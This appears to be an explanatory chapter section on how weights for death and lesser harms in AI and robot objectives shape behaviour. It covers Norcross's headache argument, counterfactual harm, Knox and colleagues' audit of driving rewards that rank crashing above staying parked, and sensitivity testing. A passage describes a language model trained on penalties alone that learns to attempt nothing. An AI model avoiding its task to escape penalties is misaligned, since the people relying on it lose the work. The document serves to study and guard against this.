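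A strict ranking avoids this but creates the opposite problem. When every action carries some risk of death, two options almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so the lesser harms almost never affect the choice, just as if c were zero. How long people stay in the smoke could then depend on a one-in-a-billion difference in estimated risk, which could easily be an error in the estimate.

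An obvious repair is to treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose it ignores differences below one in a million:

| Route | Risk of death, per million | Minutes of smoke |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 0.6 | 20 |
| C | 1.2 | 10 |

B beats A because their risks count as equal and B has less smoke. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because their risks differ by more than one in a million. A fixed limit avoids this circle by comparing each route with the same number instead of with the other routes. With a limit of one in a million, C is ruled out and the robot takes B.

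### Headaches against a death

The priority rule also depends on the disputed moral claim that no number of small harms can be as bad as a death. In a weighted sum, enough small harms can equal a death. Suppose a headache lasts four hours and has a disability weight of 0.05, so it takes away 0.2 healthy hours. A death that takes away 40 healthy years, or about 350,000 hours, then counts the same as 1.75 million headaches.

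In 1998, the philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that people who reject this conclusion contradict themselves. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, retell his argument, which uses three events:

- one person dies prematurely
- five million people have moderate headaches
- five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying

Most people think one death is worse than any number of headaches. They also think it is worse to expose five million people to a gas that gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would be expected to kill five of them, than to let one person die. But if five million people with headaches each drive to a pharmacy, at a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, most people think the relief is worth the risk. These judgments form a cycle in which the headaches are worse than the risks, the risks are worse than the death, and the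 death is worse than the headaches. Norcross resolves this by accepting that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

Opponents can reply that the drivers each take a risk for their own relief, whereas a person sacrificed to cure other people's headaches gains nothing. On this view, we should compare people's complaints one at a time, and nobody with a headache has a complaint as serious as that of the person who would die. Defenders of adding up harms answer with a series of comparisons. One death seems less bad than many people losing both legs, which seems less bad than far more people losing one, and so on until they conclude that one death is less bad than enough headaches. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which step fails.

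The pharmacy case is a strong argument against an absolute priority rule, which would forbid the drive even though all five million people want to make it. This argument is weaker when one person bears the risk and others get the relief. A designer could therefore use a weighted sum for trades within one person's life and limit the risk that anyone bears for other people's minor benefits.

### Weighting the probabilities

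Beckers and colleagues deny that there is a contradiction. In their view, people treat the familiar risk of driving as practically zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so the one-in-a-million risk has a different weight in the two comparisons. They represent this with a function w that replaces each probability before it multiplies the harm:

weighted harm = sum over possible situations of w(probability) × harm

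In their example, a car driving at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. A quick arrival is worth 1, a slower one 0.9 and a death −1,000,000. The expected score is about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, yet most people prefer cars that drive at the limit. If w turns a chance of one in two million into zero, the faster car's weighted harm is zero and the slower car's is about 0.1, which matches that preference.

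This may describe how people feel, but it is a risky rule for a fleet. Over ten million trips, the faster cars would kill ten people instead of five. The result also depends on how finely a designer divides up the situations. If a 1% risk is made up of 20,000 different kinds of accident, each with a one in two million chance, the formula ignores all of it.

Overweighting a risk can also cause deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road deaths rose. Beckers and colleagues suspect that underweighting may partly express a real preference, because people accept more risk from activities that are part of normal life. If so, a designer can count the value of those activities as a benefit without changing the probabilities.

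### Extra weight on harm the system causes

Limits and priority rules count a death that the system causes in the same way as one that it fails to prevent. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, separate the two by comparing what happens to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. With U for how well off the person is,

harm = max(0, U under the default − actual U)

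Benefit is the same difference in the other direction. The gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so a system that maximises expected utility will cause any amount of extra harm for slightly more extra benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore propose maximising

expected utility − λ × expected harm

If λ = 2, one unit of harm needs at least three units of benefit to justify it.

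Suppose half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so an objective that counts only deaths rates them equally. But treatment 1 kills no one, while half of the people treatment 2 kills would have survived without it. Treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.1, so any harm weight λ above zero favours treatment 1, which doctors also prefer.

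The extra weight also helps with a well-known objection to counting deaths, which is that it would favor killing one healthy hospital visitor if his organs could save five patients. The killing saves four lives on balance, so the formula forbids it only if λ is above 4. If the organs could save a thousand people, λ would have to exceed 999, so a designer who wants to rule out such killings altogether needs a prohibition.

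Richens and colleagues tested their method on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model built from randomised trials. U is the reduction in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero. The best dose is 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0 and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the top dose, slightly more of the drug adds much harm but almost no average effect. Lower doses can cut expected harm by 50% while reducing the effect by 0.2%, or by 90% while reducing it by 2%.

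These are calculations from a model, and nobody can check them directly, because no patient can both take a dose and go without it at the same time. Harm here means only worse symptoms than without the drug, so side effects count only if they affect the symptom score.

A λ of 100 changes the dose by about a tenth, but it would be extreme in the example of the two treatments. Even if treatment 2 killed only 0.4% of patients and cured everyone else, its score would be 0.996 − 100 × 0.002, or 0.796. Treatment 1 would still score higher, at 0.8, although 20% of its patients die. A patient who cared only about surviving would choose treatment 2.

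Richens and colleagues also prove that a system optimizing any objective based only on actions and outcomes will, after some change in the environment, choose actions that are needlessly harmful by their definition. For example, raters could teach a system to avoid treatment 2, but that lesson would be wrong if the treatments' effects later changed. The proof does not show that such a change is likely.

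### The choice of baseline

Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default. Under that default, a doctor who treats nobody causes no harm, even though half of the patients die. In the formula with λ, no treatment scores 0.5 and the original treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so leaving patients untreated scores higher once λ exceeds 3.

Their alternative sets a default level of well-being instead of a default action, and compares each action with all the others available. If the default is a cure, treatment 2 harms all of the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 80% of the patients who die after it would have survived with treatment 2, assuming the two treatments' effects are independent. Treatment 1 still does less harm, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four.

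Richens and colleagues reply that this definition is too hard to compute for models like the drug-dose model, and that it sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions. Their own method also allows other defaults, such as standard medical practice. If treatment 1 is the default, leaving everyone untreated harms 30% of patients, which removes the most serious objection.

The default level of well-being can matter just as much. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable at a well-being of 0.5, while surgery restores full health (1) but carries a small risk of death (0). If the default is 1, surgery does less harm. If the patient is used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm, so a system that only minimises harm selects medication even if the risk of death from surgery is one in a million.

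The published version of *Quantifying Harm* (2023) cites an experiment in which people chose differently in otherwise identical cases depending on whether the context was low-value or high-value, as would be expected if their defaults shifted with the context. But if the default follows people's expectations, the system will count less harm to those who are used to bad treatment.

### When one person bears the harm

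Suppose one policy is certain to injure a particular person in a town of 1,000, and another gives everyone a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same injury. The expected harm is equal, but people find singling out one victim especially troubling. Probability weighting can make either policy count as worse. The shared risk counts half as much as the certain injury if w turns 1 in 1,000 into 1 in 2,000, and five times as much if w turns it into 1 in 200.

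Beckers and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy. The designer lists groups that the system must not single out. The list can include every group of up to five people. The objective adds a penalty α whenever a listed group's average harm exceeds the whole population's by more than β. With β = 0.1, the penalty applies to the certain injury but not to the shared risk. If every available policy triggers the penalty, the system goes back to comparing total harm.

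The remedy depends on how accurately the system predicts who will be harmed. A car that can predict which pedestrian it will hit treats the harm as concentrated on that person, while a less accurate car treats it as a risk shared among pedestrians, even if both drive the same way.

### When safety requirements conflict

Limits can also conflict. A car may have to keep clear of a pedestrian, make way for an ambulance and stay on the road when no manoeuvre does all three. A controller that treats all three limits as absolute finds no solution and often stops. In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) mention robotaxis that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. Wu and Lyu reject fixed priority orders because the right compromise depends on the situation.

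Their method first finds the smallest total violation of the negotiable requirements that makes some plan possible. It then allows slightly larger violations and compares the plans by their consequences, calculating for each road user

risk = (probability of collision) × (severity) × (vulnerability)

It discards any plan that another plan beats for one road user without being worse for anyone else.

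In one simulation, an out-of-control car approaches from behind while the automated car waits at a red light. If the automated car breaks the traffic rule as little as possible, it moves slightly into an emergency lane and remains at risk of being hit. If it compares consequences, it accelerates further into the lane and gets away, breaking the rule more but reducing the risk of a collision. In the other simulation, a pedestrian steps out while an ambulance follows close behind the car, and the car turns gently left while braking smoothly.

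Wu and Lyu discard plans without using fixed weights, but they still have to choose among the remaining plans, some of which are safer for the pedestrian and others for the ambulance. In the simulations, they choose the plan closest to what a standard controller would have done. The vulnerability scores don't affect which plans are discarded, because multiplying one person's risk by the same constant in every plan doesn't change how the plans compare on that risk.

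Adding up the risks would let the scores affect the choice, but it would undervalue the pedestrian. Severity depends on the masses of both parties, so at the same probability and closing speed, hitting the 70 kg pedestrian would count about a sixth as much as hitting the five-tonne ambulance. A designer who wants to choose between those plans by harm still needs weights for the injuries.

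## Testing how behaviour changes with the weights

Raising the penalty for death often has no effect on the system's choice until one more small increase changes it. A designer can calculate where these changes happen before training. They can also use the same arithmetic to find mistakes in published objectives, including many that scored a crash above staying parked.

### Switching points

Suppose a rescue robot has three options, and D is the penalty for a death:

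| Option | Gain | Risk of death | Score at D = 10,000 | Score at D = 100,000 | Score at D = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 0 | −90 |
| Careful route | 8 | 1 in 100,000 | 7.9 | 7 | −2 |
| Staying put | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast and careful routes tie when 10 − D/10,000 equals 8 − D/100,000, which gives a D of about 22,000. The careful route ties with staying put when D is 800,000. Between these two points, D can grow 36-fold without changing the robot's choice. A team that raised D from 30,000 to 700,000 might conclude that the robot doesn't respond to D, but raising it by another 15% would stop the robot from going out.

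Some compromises are not the best option at any value of D. For example, a slow route might have a gain of 3 and a risk of 1 in 200,000, half that of the careful route. It scores higher than the careful route only if D is above 1,000,000, and higher than staying put only if D is below 600,000. A designer who wants the robot to take the slow route has to cap the allowed risk at 1 in 200,000 rather than just change D. If the slow route's gain were 5, it would be the best option for any D between 600,000 and 1,000,000.

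Errors in the estimated risks also move the switching points, because the objective multiplies D by the risk. If the robot's estimates are all ten times too low, the switching points rise to about 220,000 and 8 million. At D = 100,000, the robot then takes the fast route instead of the careful one, as it would with correct estimates and D = 10,000. An error in a single estimate can stop the robot from choosing an option at any value of D. If the robot underestimates only the fast route's risk, putting it at 1 in 100,000, it never takes the careful route, because that route then has the same estimated risk and a lower reward.

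### Crash or stay parked

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of check to published reward functions for self-driving. Of the 19 papers they reviewed, they examined ten in detail, and nine of those gave enough information to score whole trips. For each of the nine, they compared two cars, one that drives halfway to its destination and then crashes, and one that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

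Two of the rewards they list show how this can happen. The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A car that crashes after 500 metres scores about 500, while a parked car scores 0. Another reward gives a car at its ideal speed 4.9 points every tenth of a second and subtracts 10 for a collision, so about a fifth of a second at that speed offsets a crash.

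Arriving safely scores even higher than crashing, because a crash ends the trip and the car loses whatever it would have earned on the second half. These scores therefore don't mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose. The error matters when the car should not set out because it can't drive safely, for example in heavy snow.

### The crash rate that an objective accepts

A reward function can rank the parked car above the crash and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point, the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked score the same:

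G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total score of a trip. Solving for the number of successful trips per crash gives

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrival) − G(parked)]

A trip that ends in a crash covers only half the distance, so the corresponding crash rate is

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × (length of a trip)

A car that crashes more often than this scores higher by staying parked, so a higher number of kilometres per crash means a stricter safety standard. Under the seven rewards that score the crash higher than parking, driving scores higher than staying parked however often the car crashes.

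Knox and colleagues compared the results with police-reported collisions in the United States. They used the crash rates of sober and drunk 16- and 17-year-olds as very rough bounds on what American society accepts, because it allows sober teenagers to drive and forbids drunk driving. They estimated the drunk rate by multiplying the sober rate by 37. Under all nine reward functions, a car that crashed as often as a drunk teenager would still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

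The strictest of the nine reward functions subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle at v metres per second, which is 25,500 points at 5 m/s. Under this function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still score higher by driving than by parking. This may be partly because the function also subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so a car that sits still loses 60 points a minute.

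The comparison is rough. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. Police reports also miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count, though this is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Including it could shift the results in either direction.

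### How large a crash penalty has to be

Suppose a 10 km trip is worth 100 points and staying parked is worth 0. According to Goodall, a typical American driver crashes once every 257,000 km. To match that rate, the objective needs 257,000/10 − 0.5, or about 25,700, successful trips per crash. The crash therefore has to score about −2.6 million:

| Score for a crash | Crash rate at which driving and parking tie |
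|---|---|
| −1,000 | One per 105 km |
| −69,400 | One per 6,900 km (37 times the typical rate) |
| −2.6 million | One per 257,000 km (the typical rate) |

A penalty of 1,000 allows a crash rate about 2,400 times a typical driver's, even though the penalty is ten times the value of the trip.

The 2.6 million penalty is a safety standard, not an estimate of how bad a crash is. At that weight, a car exactly as safe as a typical driver gains nothing by driving, although typical drivers think their trips are worthwhile. If the trip is worth $20, the penalty is about $514,000 per crash, which is far too high for a scraped bumper and far too low for a death. At the official value of $13.7 million, a death would be 68.5 million points. A designer who sets a separate penalty for each severity can use the formula to check the average penalty, weighted by how often each kind of crash happens.

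### Large penalties and learning

The usual objection is that a penalty in the millions would stop a car from ever learning to drive, just as a large D stopped the inexperienced robot from trying to cross the room. Knox and colleagues' answer, as the first section described, is to raise the collision weight in stages during training. In the example above, driving beats parking for a car that crashes on a share q of its trips only if the crash penalty is below 100 × (1 − q)/q:

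| Share of trips that end in a crash | Largest penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 million |
| 1 in 25,700 | About 2.6 million |

The weight could therefore start in the hundreds and reach 2.6 million only when the car drives as safely as a person. Once the weight reaches its true value, the best policy is the same as if it had started there. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They left testing these methods in practice to later work, so they have shown that low penalties aren't logically necessary, but not that large ones are easy to train with.

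The low penalties in the audit probably came from how the teams chose them. All eight teams that described their process wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car on it, and adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. This fits the weights to one simulator, one learning algorithm and one length of training. It also favours that algorithm in any later comparison with others.

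Trial and error catches some mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no car that drove in circles to collect progress points, and they suspect the teams would have noticed and fixed such behaviour. But a designer who watches a car drive around a simulator never sees it decide whether to set out in a snowstorm, so an error in that choice can remain however much the designer tunes. Knox and colleagues accept tuning in two cases: when it affects only a separate reward meant to guide learning, and when watching the system teaches designers something new about what they want.

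Outsiders often can't run these checks because papers leave out the details they need. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

### The same check on newer rewards

Nobody appears to have repeated the full audit on the driving rewards of 2025 and 2026, but the formula is easy to apply to single examples. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. A parked car scores 0, so a crash that ends the trip scores lower than parking, as it should. But driving still has a higher average score than parking unless more than 57% of trips end in a crash. Cars in this simulation can also continue after a collision, and a car that hits something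 and then reaches the goal scores 0.25, more than if it had stayed parked.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision, so the average score stays positive until about 67% of trips end in a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, which puts the limit at about 63%. Both also add rewards and penalties during the trip, which could raise or lower these limits.

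A car with a high limit may still be safe. Li and Okhrin's car used a reward with the same values as the last one here, but it also had to keep a separate measure of risk below a ceiling. The simulated drivers in the first example may never need to decide whether to leave home. Still, using one of these rewards on its own in a real car would repeat the error that Knox and colleagues found.

### One system, many weights

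Calculating switching points on paper assumes that the system always finds the best option. Researchers can see what a trained system does by retraining it at each penalty value, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues did in their chain-walk, but this is slow for larger problems.

Sisask et al. (2026) avoid the retraining in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They draw each simulated driver's weights at random and give the driver most of them as inputs, so a single network learns to drive under many different weights. They did this to fill the simulation with varied drivers, but a tester could use the same method to hold the traffic fixed, change only the collision weight and record when the behaviour changes.

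Their reward function gives 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C lies between 0 and 1. A collision at 10 m/s therefore cancels the points from eight waypoints when C = 1 and carries no penalty when C = 0.

A tester would have to watch for a jump at C = 0.5, because a collision also ends the driver's run at or above that value. At 10 m/s, a driver with C = 0.49 loses 0.98 points and keeps collecting waypoints, while a driver with C = 0.5 loses 1 point and every waypoint still to come. Drivers may suddenly become more careful there, but the rule for ending a run would explain that better than the extra 0.02 points.

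The effect of a reward can also depend on the test conditions. When Abouelazm and colleagues used all four levels of their hierarchy of objectives instead of only the top two, without the risk term, collisions fell from 42.5% to 35.5% of runs in lighter traffic. In heavy traffic they stayed almost the same, at 61.9% and 62.7%. Someone who tested only in lighter traffic could have concluded that the extra terms make the car safer everywhere.

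### Sepsis treatment under different rewards

Medical researchers can't try out weights on patients, but they can check whether different weights lead to different recommendations. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* describes such a test for systems that choose treatments for sepsis.

The 2020 study compares a system that learns from a short-term reward at every step with systems that learn from the patient's condition at the end of the stay or later. The long-term rewards combine the final organ-failure score with survival, and a setting called C determines the weight of each. If the training method is robust, the systems should recommend broadly similar treatments whichever reward they learn from.

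If the recommendations change with C, the balance between organ failure and survival affects treatment, and somebody has to choose that balance. If the short-term reward leads to different treatments from all the long-term ones, it is probably a poor substitute for them, or the system has failed to learn from rewards that come so late. Training each version several times would help rule out chance. But old records can't show what would have happened under other treatments, so a difference in recommendations doesn't show which version is better for patients.

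Later results from Xu and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward does matter, because their outcome-only reward had the lowest estimated return for both ventilation and sepsis.

### Driving without a collision penalty

Setting a weight to zero shows how much it contributed. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with a reward based partly on a vision-language model, which interprets images and describes them in words. When the model detects danger, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, the reward favours a lower speed. The reward normally also includes a large penalty for any collision. In one experiment, the researchers removed that penalty and retrained their car and two rivals.

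On the test routes, removing the penalty made little difference:

| Car | Collisions per run, with penalty | Without | Routes completed, with penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.20 | 0.20 | 57% | 50% |
| VLM-RL | 0.10 | 0.13 | 40% | 40% |
| ChatScene-PPO | 0.60 | 0.53 | 40% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that their car can learn to avoid collisions from the model's judgements alone. However, a collision with another vehicle still ended the episode. The car's reward is never negative, so it loses future reward when an episode ends early, which works like a penalty.

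Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists provide a cleaner test, because in this experiment the car lost no points for them and they didn't end the episode. Over the whole of training, the DriveVLM-RL car had an average of 476 such collisions, compared with 556 for ChatScene-PPO and 608 for VLM-RL. But its total had a standard deviation of 176 across the three training runs, so its lower average could be due to chance. By the end of training, 27% of its recent episodes still included at least one such collision. The model's warnings may have reduced these collisions, but they didn't remove the need for a weight on hitting people.

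### Penalties with nothing else

The same study includes the opposite case, a car whose reward was −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. It learned to stay almost still, covering an average of 14 metres per training episode, compared with 1,347 for the DriveVLM-RL car. It completed none of the test routes.

The car that barely drives had a collision rate of 8% per episode, compared with 19% for the other car, but it had 131 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.6. A tester who looked only at the rate per episode would pick it over the other car.

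Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found the same problem in language models. They trained a model to prove theorems and penalised every step that the proof checker rejected, with no reward for finishing a proof. In all three training runs, success fell to about zero, because a model that attempts nothing incurs no penalties. When they added credit for progress, two runs still collapsed and the third reached perfect scores.

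Their training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts all fail, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors. A reward for success gives them all 0, so the model learns nothing from it. A penalty of 1 per error gives them 0, −1, −2 and −3, so the attempt with no errors scores 1.5 points above average and is reinforced, even if it did nothing. Many versions of the method also divide by the spread of the scores. When every attempt fails, this cancels out the size of the penalty, so a tiny penalty pushes the model towards inaction as strongly as a huge one.

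Li and Shi's remedy is to keep a reward for completing the task, pair the penalty with credit for following the rule, and show the model a few examples of compliant behaviour. They phase out the penalty and the credit once the model reliably complies. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, the model then had a high success rate and almost no violations. On a set of real command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13, so the model did not reduce harm simply by doing less. Its success rate was 10%, compared with 12% without the penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs.

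None of these tasks involves physical harm, and Li and Shi warn that the effect sizes in the theorem experiment are noisy. The results are still clear enough to show that a test of a harm weight has to measure both how well the system does its job and how much harm it causes. Otherwise, a system that does nothing will get the best result.

### A short procedure

A designer can start by listing the exchange rates that the objective implies, after allowing for step length and discounting. Restating "D = 37.7 million" as "The car accepts an extra 1 in 38 million risk of death to save one traveller a minute" gives regulators and passengers a claim they can dispute. For a vehicle, the list should include the crash-or-parked comparison and the number of kilometres per crash at which driving stops being worthwhile.

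The next step is to find the switching points in a set of realistic situations. The team can record the average benefit, the probability of death and the average time in an unsafe state for each trained policy. The score is a weighted sum of these three numbers, so the team can recalculate it for any D and c without retraining. If D is 750,000 and a switching point lies at 800,000, an error of 7% in D changes what the system does, and the team should look closely at both options. New weights can lead to a policy that nobody has trained yet, so the team should also retrain the system several times at each of a few values on each side.

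Finally, the designer should vary the weights and the risk estimates together. This table shows the rescue robot's choice among its original three options:

| Robot's risk estimates | D = 10,000 | D = 100,000 | D = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | Fast route | Fast route | Careful route |
| Correct | Fast route | Careful route | Staying put |
| Ten times too high | Careful route | Staying put | Staying put |

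With correct risk estimates, the robot takes the careful route at D = 100,000. It still does so if D is 40% higher or lower, the range that official guidance suggests for the value of a statistical life. But its choice changes if the risk estimates are ten times too high or too low. For this robot, better data on how often each route kills people would help more than a more precise D.
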